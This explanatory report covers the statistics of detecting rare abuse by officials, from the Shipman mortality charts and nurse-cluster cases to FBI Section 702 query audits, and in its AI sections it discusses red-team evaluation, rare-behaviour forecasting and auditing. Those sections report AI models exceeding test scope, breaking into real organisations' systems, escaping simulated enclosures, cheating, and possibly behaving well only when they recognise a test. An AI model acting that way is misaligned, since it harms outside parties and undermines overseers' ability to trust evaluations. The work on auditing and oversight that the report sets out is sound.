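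The number of deaths was harder to disguise. In 2001 Richard Baker compared the death certificates Shipman had signed with those of other local doctors, counting patients who had died at home or in the practice. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, report that Baker's estimate of 224 excess deaths among patients aged 65 or over almost exactly matched the number of victims in that age group that the inquiry later confirmed.

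In 2003 David Spiegelhalter and three co-authors found, in retrospect, that a sequential chart of deaths among the family doctor Harold Shipman's patients would have raised the alarm at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. A patient killed in January 1986 was the 65th of his 260 confirmed and probable victims, so the alarm would have come after about 64 deaths and before nearly 200 more. Spiegelhalter and Best stress that Shipman was detectable only in theory, because nobody had mortality figures for individual family doctors.

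The inquiry then commissioned Paul Aylin, Nicky Best and two colleagues at Imperial College London to find out how many other doctors such a system would flag. They ran CUSUM charts on 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after adjustment for patients' ages, so they made the charts allow more for differences between patients that the data did not record. They also set the thresholds to account for testing so many doctors at once.

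*Following Shipman* (2003), the team's paper, reports that 33 doctors, including Shipman, crossed a threshold meant to detect a rise of two standard deviations in mortality. A stricter threshold of four standard deviations flagged 12, again including Shipman. If the same shares held among the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales, the first threshold would have flagged about 860 doctors other than Shipman, and the second about 290.

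The Imperial team designed the first threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, where a false alarm means that a doctor's death rate was not really high. Many of the doctors behind the 32 alarms out of 33 probably did have high death rates, for innocent reasons such as looking after nursing homes, so their alarms were not false in this sense.

Five of the 11 other doctors flagged by the stricter threshold practised in West Sussex. Billett, Kendall and Old (2005) followed them up in *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*. Death rates among the five doctors' patients were 45 to 139 percent above the county average, after allowing for age and sex. Two experienced family doctors read the files of 153 dead patients and found no evidence of poor care. Billett and colleagues concluded that the nursing-home residents among the patients were the most likely explanation for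 the high death rates, and called the investigation "time-consuming and costly".

The reassurance is weaker than it sounds. In 39 of the 153 cases, neither reviewer was willing to say they would have signed the death certificate, mainly because the notes contained too little information. The reviewers also knew which doctors they were investigating and why, and looked at only one year for each. Since Shipman falsified records, a similar review might have cleared him too.

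The Shipman case is close to ideal for detection by a chart. Every death is registered, whatever cause the doctor writes down, and Shipman killed often enough to change the total. The enforcement authority's auditors would need a count that is equally hard to falsify, such as account freezes confirmed by banks, and they would have to keep it for each official. If one official in an office of ten doubled their own freezes, the office's total would rise by only 10 percent. Health planners faced this difficulty when Spiegelhalter and Best were writing, because of proposals to register patients with practices instead of individual doctors.

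### Clusters that accuse innocent people

Suspicious clusters will occur somewhere by chance. If 1,000 events fall on random days of the year, any particular day has less than a 1 percent chance of having eight or more, but the chance that at least one day does is over 93 percent. Green and colleagues give this example in a report that the Royal Statistical Society commissioned because of concern about nurses and doctors accused of killing patients. With millions of health workers, a one-in-ten-million coincidence will happen to some of them.

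Courts have heard much smaller probabilities. When the American nurse Jane Bolding stood trial in 1988, an epidemiologist put the chance of so many cardiac arrests among her patients at one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the figures were evidence that she was present, but not that she had committed any criminal act.

The probability that coincidence would produce the observed deaths can be tiny even when the suspect is probably innocent. Green and colleagues put the prior odds that a given health worker is a serial killer at around one in millions. Suppose they are 1 to 4 million, and that the observed deaths are a million times as likely if the nurse is a murderer as if they are a coincidence. The odds of murder are then 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. This is the base-rate problem again, except that a false alarm here accuses a named person.

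The count of incidents may be biased. A Dutch court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of murder in 2003 after an expert testified that the chance of so many incidents during her shifts was 1 in 342 million. Later analyses raised that figure to perhaps 1 in 25, according to a Royal Statistical Society report by Green and colleagues, and another court acquitted her in 2010. In *There to care; not to kill*, Gill (2026) gives a corrected figure of 1 in 50 and says that investigators left out events that had raised no suspicion because de Berk was absent. Medical experts told the court that they had judged some incidents unnatural because she was present. Gill co-wrote the Royal Statistical Society report, so the two accounts are not independent. He also campaigned for de Berk and now campaigns for a retrial of the convicted British nurse Lucy Letby.

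Such omissions can make a coincidence look much less likely than it is. Suppose a nurse works half of all shifts and was on duty for all ten suspicious incidents. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 1,024. But if investigators overlooked five similar incidents on shifts the nurse didn't work, the nurse was present for 10 out of 15, and the probability of being present for at least that many by chance is 15 percent.

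Work patterns can also create a link between an official and bad outcomes, even when the count is unbiased. In one hospital most deaths occurred in the morning, when most nurses were on duty, so most full-time nurses experienced more deaths at work than away from it. In the case of the Italian nurse Daniela Poggiali, whom the courts later exonerated, staff often recorded deaths when they checked patients at the change of shift. She usually arrived before one handover and left after the next, so deaths recorded at both fell within her shifts. Similarly, an official who gets the hardest fraud cases will freeze more accounts without doing anything wrong.

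Green and colleagues recommend that a panel independent of both the suspect and the employer guide the investigation, and that experts judge each case without knowing who was involved. At the authority, auditors could define what counts as a suspicious freeze before looking at anyone's record. They could then remove officials' names and mix the flagged official's files with those of colleagues who do similar work. Billett and colleagues say they could have used both masking and comparison files with more time and money.

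Evidence of guilt has to come from a source other than the count that triggered the alarm. In Shipman's case, police learned that some former patients' wills had been altered in his favour. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend the charts as a screening tool that leads to a cautious investigation in several stages.

### Stopping an audit early

Sequential tests can also shorten an ordinary audit. In *Sequential Audit Sampling with Statistical Guarantees* (Kato and Nakagawa, 2026), the auditor draws items one at a time and compares the running error rate with an upper and a lower limit after each draw. The auditor concludes that the population's error rate is too high if the running rate crosses the upper limit, and acceptable if it crosses the lower one. While the rate stays between the limits, the auditor keeps drawing, if necessary until they have read every item.

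To set the limits, Kato and Nakagawa simulate thousands of audits of two populations, one with an error rate slightly below the tolerable rate and one slightly above it. They choose the tightest limits that keep the risk of each wrong verdict to about 5 percent. They also test the method on three public datasets, each in 1,000 random orders.

| Dataset | Share of problem cases | Tolerable rate | Average number read | Correct verdicts |
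|---|---|---|---|---|
| 776 Indian audit records | 39.3% | 30% | 34 | 97.8% |
| 6,752 company records from 2000 | 1.27% | 1% | 913 | 95.4% |
| 5,627 company records from 2014 | 0.07% | 1% | 429 | 100% |

In the last row, which is the relevant one for rare abuse, only four of the 5,627 companies had misstated their accounts, and the audit accepted the population every time. This was correct, because four cases are far below the tolerable rate of 1 percent. But an ordinary random sample of 429 would miss all four about 73 percent of the time. The method saves work by stopping once a high error rate is unlikely, which is much too early for someone looking for a few cases.

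In an audit meant to discover abuse, the stopping rule would have to be to end at the first abuse found. The authority's auditors need 259,000 readings for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of ten abuses. If there are ten and they stop at the first, they will read about 88,000 on average. If there are none, the rule saves no readings, because they have to complete all 259,000.

### Complaints and tips

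A victim who knows about a wrongful decision can complain without waiting for auditors to sample it. Suppose a fifth of the authority's victims complain and investigators uphold half of those complaints. Each abuse then has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, and the chance of discovering at least one of the ten is 65 percent. This chance does not depend on the sampling fraction. If the authority made ten times as many decisions, it would stay at 65 percent as long as investigators could keep up with the complaints.

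Investigators may struggle to keep up with complaints. If people also complain about 1 percent of proper decisions, investigators receive about 10,000 complaints a year, and only two of them, on average, concern abuse. If investigators can look into only 2,000 complaints, chosen at random, the chance of confirming at least one abuse falls to 18 percent. That is still nine times the chance if perfect reviewers checked 2,000 random decisions instead.

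Fraud investigators rely heavily on tips. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about frauds that people commit against their own employers, and its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent. Tips have been the most common method in every edition since 1996, but they are not fast, as a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

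These figures cover only a selected set of frauds. According to the method statement for ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2026), each examiner described the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The survey therefore omits undiscovered frauds, along with smaller and unsolved ones. If tips exposed 4 of every 100 frauds, other methods exposed 5 and the remaining 91 stayed hidden, tips would account for 44 percent of known cases. The survey is good evidence that tips outperform other methods among large, solved frauds, but it does not measure what share of all frauds they catch.

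People also have to be willing to report abuse and have somewhere to report it. A Health Foundation summary of the Shipman Inquiry links the lack of complaints before 1998 to reverence for doctors and to poor reporting arrangements. The first concerns came from other doctors, who noticed how many of Shipman's patients were dying. Victims of the enforcement authority may fear that a complaint will bring another inspection, and an employee may be unwilling to report an abuse to the manager who ordered it. Both need a way to report abuse without going through the officials involved.

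Most of Shipman's victims could not complain, and their families had little reason to suspect murder. Many abuses of official power also draw no complaint from the target, who never learns of them. Someone whose messages an agency has searched, or whose name is on a secret watchlist, may notice nothing. An applicant whose permit never arrives may blame ordinary delay. If the victims of five of the authority's ten abuses never learn of them, the chance that a victim's complaint exposes at least one of the ten falls from 65 to 41 percent.

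Notifying people once an investigation is over would restore some of that protection. Where secrecy has to last, colleagues are often the only possible source of a tip, so auditors have a reason to concentrate on secret decisions. Suppose 100,000 of the authority's decisions are secret. If auditors use 1,800 of their 2,000 readings on those, and recognise every abuse they read, their chance of finding at least one of the five secret abuses rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. The other 200 readings give everyone else little protection, but those people can at least complain for themselves.

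## Finding rare behaviour in AI systems

Auditors of human officials can only study decisions the officials have already made. If the enforcement authority handed its decisions to an AI system, auditors could also rerun the system, giving it the same case a thousand times, changing one detail, or inventing cases to see what makes it misbehave. An official would notice the repetition, but a fresh copy of the system has no memory of earlier runs.

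Before releasing a model, AI developers send it hundreds or thousands of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and count how many do. A test that produces no harmful answers has limits similar to those of a clean audit sample.

### What a clean test proves

The rule of three turns a clean test into an upper limit on the rate of harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks instead how much a clean test should change someone's mind. The measure is the likelihood ratio of the result:

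likelihood ratio = (chance of the result if the system is unsafe) / (chance of the result if it is safe)

The new odds that the system is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the evidence of safety from a clean test.

Kaur calls a system unsafe if it has a harm rate of p and safe if it has half that rate, because a 50 percent reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. For n independent prompts and no harmful answer, the ratio is

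[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

AdvBench, a widely cited test set, has 520 prompts. A system that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would pass it 59 percent of the time, and one that does so for 1 in 2,000 would pass 77 percent of the time. A system that never gives harmful answers would always pass, so the likelihood ratio between the 1-in-2,000 system and a safe one is 0.77, and a pass is almost no evidence of safety. Someone who began with even odds between those two would lower the probability that the system is unsafe from 50 to 44 percent.

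The rarer the harm, the more clean prompts it takes to change the odds:

| Harm rate of the unsafe system | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column applies depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who initially thinks a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs the last column.

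Kaur also works out the lowest harm rate that a test of a given size can address. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts and want a clean result to at least halve the odds, the limit is about 1.4 in 100,000. The authority's rate of ten abuses in a million decisions, or 1 in 100,000, is just below that limit, so a clean test of this size would not meet the standard.

Real tests are usually weaker than their size suggests, because testers write many prompts as variations on a few templates. If 520 prompts come in families of ten and the answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

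### What clean tests and searches can still show

Kaur disagrees with critics who conclude that safety tests are close to worthless. If the harm rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, a test of 520 prompts with no harmful answers cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of almost 14. Even one harmful answer among the 520 would be evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five. If the two possible rates are near 1 in 100,000, with one again twice the other, a clean test lowers the odds of the higher rate by less than half a percent, while one harmful answer roughly doubles them.

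Testers can also search for failures instead of sending a fixed list of prompts. Suppose experts who adapt their attacks as they go can get a harmful answer from 90 percent of unsafe systems but only 10 percent of safe ones. If they fail, the likelihood ratio is 10/90, or 0.11. About 4,400 clean random prompts would provide equally strong evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

Kaur's percentages are illustrative rather than measured, and the strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on the difference between them. If a team could break 90 percent of unsafe systems and 85 percent of safe ones, five failed campaigns would be slightly weaker evidence than one failed campaign by the first team. A campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

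To learn how often a search catches unsafe systems, testers need a positive control, a system they know is unsafe. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that the AI developer Anthropic built by deliberately training a model on 80 tasks it could pass by cheating. In security tests, that model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack simulated outside systems. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same tests.

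That result is more informative than a clean test alone, because the simulations had exposed a bad model. But it is evidence only about reckless cheating. A system that someone had altered to refuse permits to one journalist could pass the same simulations.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only whether each answer was harmful discards information about near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures at a much larger scale than the test. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that sending it again produces the harmful behaviour. A model may refuse a question in every test and still answer it once in 10,000 attempts.

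The forecast depends on how fast the largest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries rises. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in 10^6 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10^3. The tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will do so once in 10^1.5 attempts, or about 32, and the worst of 100,000 once in 10^0.75, or about 6. A developer could therefore expect a serious failure after release without having seen one in testing.

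Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, the top scores should fall close to a straight line. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives the forecast for the worst of n queries.

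The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-written queries for each. The models were two versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and the base models behind them. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more, and compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

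| What they forecast | Typical error, straight line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probability of the worst query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries that often produce harm | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

Many of these probabilities were minute because they referred to one exact sentence, so a forecast that is off by a factor of 50 can still be useful. It can distinguish one in a billion from one in a thousand, but not one in a thousand from one in 10,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

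In a more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained a key piece of the instructions. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, and correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. Their average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 for questions where no test had yet made the model choose such an option more than half the time. Developers most need accurate forecasts for those questions.

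The method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that the ten highest scores show how the extremes behave. The first assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model, and the second fails when abuse is targeted. If a system treats 20 named people badly and everyone else fairly, a test that includes none of the 20 contains no near misses to extrapolate from. The fitted line would describe only ordinary variation and would not predict the jump in scores for those 20 people.

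Several later papers reduce the computation needed for these measurements. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start generating many answers and repeatedly shift computation towards the partial answers that look most likely to become harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its own more precise estimates in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines estimates that need less computation with extreme value theory, but it forecasts from 30 percent of 7,725 queries to the other 70 percent, a much smaller extrapolation than from 1,000 queries to 90,000.

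*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of real use become less precise as behaviour becomes rarer, and offers a way to estimate severe behaviour without access to a model's internals. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that the extremes of their risk scores are easier to extrapolate. This could help a developer who wants accurate forecasts, but someone who has planted an abuse has no reason to make it predictable.

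### Running the system for every person

Auditors don't need to predict who will be targeted if they can test everyone. Suppose the authority's AI system can decide cases about any of 10 million residents, and someone has altered it to refuse every application from 20 of them. An auditor submits the same routine permit application in the names of 100,000 randomly chosen residents. Each target has a 1 percent chance of being in the sample, so the chance of testing at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent.

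Submitting the application in all 10 million names would reach every target. At 12 cents a run, roughly what the AI check of software warnings cost per case, this would cost $1.2 million. Only 2 in a million residents are targets, far too few for 100,000 random prompts to detect reliably, but a full review does not depend on a sample.

AI systems can give different answers to the same input, so some refusals will be accidental. If the system refuses 1 percent of proper applications by chance, the first pass produces about 100,000 refusals besides the 20 deliberate ones. The auditor can run those names three more times. Only about one person in a million would be refused all three times by chance, so the repeats would leave the 20 targets and probably nobody else. Rereading a human official's file removes far fewer false alarms, because the file stays the same.

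A subtler alteration might make the system refuse a target only one time in ten. The first pass would then catch, on average, two of the 20 targets. If the auditor ran every refused name another 100 times and kept those with at least eight refusals, about one untargeted name would remain by chance, and the chance of keeping at least one target would be about 81 percent. In total, this would take 20 million runs.

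A person still has to examine the remaining names. The system may keep refusing someone because of a database error, or because they share a name with a convicted fraudster.

### Missing context and altered copies

Running the system for every person reveals the abuse only if the test reproduces the conditions that trigger it. The system might refuse a critic only when they apply for a permit to hold a demonstration in the month before an election. Testing every person on 50 types of application in each of 12 months would take 6 billion runs, or $720 million at the same price. If an official triggered the abuse by typing an instruction into the live case, such as "treat this applicant as high risk", a rerun without those words would not reveal it. Auditors therefore need a record of everything the system received, including instructions and the data it looked up.

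Ordinary safety tests have a similar gap. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the test sets represent deliberate attacks. But a clean test result does not put an upper limit on harm in real use unless there is some reason to think that the tests resemble real cases.

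The authority could also give auditors an unaltered copy and keep the altered one in service, or substitute harmless answers during the test. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated answer substitution with 1,500 small models that gave yes-or-no answers. For some queries, the simulated developer reported the model's answer to a different input. The researchers trained detectors to tell honest reports from manipulated ones.

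When shown an honest and a manipulated report, detectors that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers picked the right one 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. Using more queries or larger detectors did not help. Access to the model's raw score and internal calculations raised accuracy to about 69 percent on average. The layer closest to the input was among the most useful, probably because it retained details of the query that later layers had lost.

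The authority could check more reliably by comparing a digital fingerprint of the test copy with one taken from the system that makes the live decisions. Auditors could also send some test cases through the live system unannounced.

Access matters less for other questions. Goyal and colleagues found that auditors estimating how differently a model treats two groups gained more from extra queries and computing power than from seeing inside the model. For detecting lies by large language models, 100 labelled transcripts with access to one internal layer were slightly more useful than 3,000 without that access. But detectors that were 99 percent accurate on the kind of lie they had trained on, by the same pairwise measure, averaged only 67 percent on new kinds. An auditor would have the same difficulty detecting a pretext that nobody had used before.

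Outside investigators often get much less access than this. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days to investigate seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

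### Systems that recognise tests

An unaltered copy of an AI system can still mislead auditors if it behaves well only when it detects a test. Ten million identical permit applications in one night would be easy to recognise as a test, and repeating them would not help because the system would recognise them every time. Auditors can make tests harder to detect by basing them on real cases and mixing them with live ones over several months.

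A positive control also provides weaker evidence when a model can recognise tests. As Kaur points out, a search may expose a model that testers have made unsafe but miss one that detects the test and hides its unsafe behaviour. The search then appears better at separating safe from unsafe systems than it is.

A dispute from October 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether an AI model behaves well in general or only when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5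 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being evaluated.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two related limitations of its assessment. Models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, and some harmful behaviour that appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find than expected. An alteration aimed at 20 named people would be an extreme example of the second limitation.

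The evaluation group METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did not have the access set out in Anthropic's new terms for independent evaluators, because METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced those terms.

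Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even so, outsiders who see only a developer's own report can check the report's reasoning but cannot find rare behaviour missing from it.

### Searching the records

Auditors can also search existing records of a system's behaviour. Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it says automated reviewers generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes the finding that Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems in three incidents involving six runs.

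A random sample of 2,000 of those runs would have had about an 8 percent chance of including any of the six. Reviewers would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95 percent chance. Nobody had to rely on sampling, because computers could search all the runs.

The search still missed an incident, because its list of transcripts was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to find the runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and that the agent overlooked a batch of them. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January.

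Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents again is some evidence that the search is sensitive. A search that recognised less than 47 percent of such incidents would find all four less than 5 percent of the time. But the four are a narrow test because they all came from evaluations built by the same partner. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, which may share its blind spots.

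Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further, less serious cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal impact.

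Most of these actions leave technical traces, such as a network address or a command on someone else's server, that a computer can search for in hundreds of millions of records. But a politically motivated permit refusal may contain nothing unusual. The clearest sign could be that the same application succeeds under another name, which auditors would learn only by rerunning it with the name changed.

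## A real case: audits of FBI searches of foreign-intelligence data

The US Justice Department has audited FBI searches of data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act by sampling, by adding checks for sensitive categories and by reading every search on a list. It has also found searches missing from the list. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies obtain the calls and emails of foreigners abroad from US companies without a separate court order for each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI receives data on only about 3 percent of targets, and its staff can search that data by name, phone number or email address. Every search must look for foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts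 and be no broader than necessary. Extra rules apply to searches for a "US person", broadly an American.

### 98 percent compliance and a search for a senator

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the programme every year. In an April 2023 opinion, it found that after a series of reforms, more than 98 percent of the FBI's searches met the search standard, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The same opinion disclosed improper searches for information about a US senator and state-level figures. The FBI told only the senator about the searches.

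The court called the progress encouraging. But according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), it also noted that the department's National Security Division could examine only a fraction of the searches, so serious violations might have gone undetected.

A random audit's chance of catching a single improper search is no higher than the fraction of searches it reviews. An early audit by the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing covered the year to March 2021, and its sample included 1,385 searches with US-person terms. The FBI ran about 853,000 such searches in the year to November 2020. If the auditors had sampled evenly from that many, each search would have had about a 1 in 616 chance of selection, close to the 1 in 500 at the enforcement authority. The true chance was probably lower, because the FBI ran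 far more searches in early 2021 and some of the sample came from other surveillance powers.

The sample was still large enough to expose a widespread problem. Only 82 percent of its 2,159 searches met the standard, compared with 96 percent of the 558 searches in a second audit, which covered July 2021 to March 2022. That improvement is about twelve times its standard error, so it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

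### One search or 19,000

FBI users could also search for many people in one batch with a single justification. In 2020 and 2021 the division reported batches that broke the rules, including one that covered people arrested during the protests of summer 2020 and others that covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Each name counts as a separate violation in an error rate, although one bad decision may have produced thousands of them.

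The table compares the effect of adding one improper search to a year's total with the effect of adding 19,000. It assumes all other searches were proper. The totals are the official estimates, which count repeated searches for the same term once.

| Year to November | US-person searches | Error rate with one improper search | Error rate with 19,000 more, all improper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 0.00003% | 0.6% |
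| 2022 | 119,383 | 0.0008% | 14% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 0.002% | 25% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 0.02% | 77% |

In a quiet year, the donor searches would dominate the rate, while a search for a senator's messages would hardly change it.

Random sampling reliably finds large batches. If auditors drew 1 search in 1,000 at random, they would read about 19 of the 19,000, and the chance of missing the whole batch would be less than one in 100 million. But the National Security Division mainly reviewed one field office at a time, so it could miss an entire batch if an office ran it outside the period under review.

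A drop in improper batch searches also explains much of the later improvement. The division had found tens of thousands of improper searches in batches from 2019 to 2021. In June 2021 the FBI began to require a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, and in September 2023 it extended the rule to all batches. Since then the division has found only two batch searches that failed the standard.

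Another change in 2021 prevented many accidental violations. Until then, FBI systems included Section 702 data in a search unless the user opted out, so some users searched the data without knowing it. Now users have to opt in. Among the searches that the division reviewed, the share failing the standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and to less than 1 percent in the year from April 2024. This helps the people whose messages the FBI no longer searches by mistake, but the opt-in requirement would not have stopped an agent who wanted to look up a political opponent.

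### Approval before the search, full review afterwards

In March 2022 the FBI introduced a separate procedure for sensitive searches. A search about a public official, a political candidate, a political organisation or the news media needed approval from the FBI's Deputy Director and a senior lawyer. A search about a religious organisation or its prominent members needed a lawyer's approval.

Congress put most of these rules into law in April 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The act also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every US-person search in advance, and barred political appointees from approving sensitive or batch searches. It required the Justice Department to audit, within 180 days, every search that the FBI labelled as concerning a US person. In stratified sampling terms, these searches became a fully reviewed stratum.

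The National Security Division reviewed 9,089 such searches from the first year and found 127 noncompliant, which gives a compliance rate of 98.6 percent.

| What was wrong | Searches |
|---|---|
| Typing error in the search term | 37 |
| Search broader than the approved one | 13 |
| Too few facts to justify the search | 18 |
| No lawyer's approval | 49 |
| Inadequate written justification | 3 |
| No Deputy Director's approval for a search about the media | 7 |

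Only the 68 searches in the first three rows failed the search standard itself. Almost half of the missing approvals came from the first two months, when the rule was new.

Full review was practical because the FBI was running so few searches. If each reviewer checked ten searches a day, 9,089 searches would keep between four and five reviewers busy for a year. The nearly three million searches of 2021 would have required about 1,500 reviewers.

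FBI users labelled 1,075 of the 9,089 searches as sensitive. The division found none that failed the search standard and nine that lacked a required approval. Seven of the nine are the media searches in the table. The user had marked them as sensitive on the request form, but the lawyer who approved the request did not point out that the Deputy Director also had to approve the searches. The user then ran them without the sensitive label.

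Finding no failures among 1,075 searches is much stronger evidence than finding none in a sample of that size, because reviewers read every sensitive search that was correctly labelled. It is still uncertain whether they would have recognised an abuse. They cannot log in to the FBI's systems, so they work from weekly logs, approval forms and written justifications, and sometimes email questions to the person who ran the search. They can spot a typing error by comparing the search term with the form, but an invented reason for reading a journalist's messages is much harder to spot.

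The DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on the division's legal determinations and did not evaluate individual searches itself, so its 98.6 percent figure is not an independent check of those determinations.

The FBI's internal auditors were also checking the same US-person searches. Comparing two independent reviews can show how much each one misses. If one office found 100 violations and the other found 90, with 81 in common, the second office would have found 81 percent of the first office's violations, and both would have missed about two. The Inspector General considered a direct comparison impractical, partly because the two offices applied different rules and shared information. Even a good comparison would not count searches whose false justifications convinced both offices.

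Auditors could also learn from requests that the FBI turned down, such as repeated attempts to search for the same reporter. Paul Abbate, the Deputy Director until January 2025, recalled refusing several sensitive searches, but the FBI keeps no record of refusals. The Inspector General recommended keeping one and suggested that a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI replied that this would take resources without adding privacy protection.

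Approval by the Deputy Director offers little protection if the pressure for a search comes from above. The FBI counts only its Director as a political appointee. Dan Bongino, who became Deputy Director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee, but the FBI appointed him to a career post, so the ban on political appointees approving searches did not apply to him. The Inspector General found no violations, and Bongino declined an interview.

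### Searches with the wrong label

The full review covers only searches that FBI users label as concerning a US person. If a user mislabels such a search, it is left out of the full review and also runs without the approval and written justification. In 2021 the division found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches, over 90 percent of which were US-person searches labelled as something else.

The division samples the remaining searches. In a random sample of 498 from May and June 2024, it found four that were noncompliant, including two US-person searches with the wrong label. That is an error rate of 0.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 2 percent.

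Reviews of 18 field offices and one headquarters division covered another 10,667 searches. Reviewers judged 149 of them noncompliant, which again gives a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. The 149 included 64 US-person searches with the wrong label, two of them sensitive searches that should have had special approval. One user, who had relied on outdated guidance, accounted for 37 of the 66 wrong labels in the two sets of reviews. Because one person made more than half of these errors, a different choice of offices could easily have produced a much higher or lower number of wrong labels.

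Suppose the FBI ran 100,000 searches a year with the non-US label. At the rates from the field offices, about 600 of them would actually concern Americans and about 19 would be sensitive. The estimate of 19 is based on only two cases, so anything from about 2 to 68 would be plausible, before allowing for clustering.

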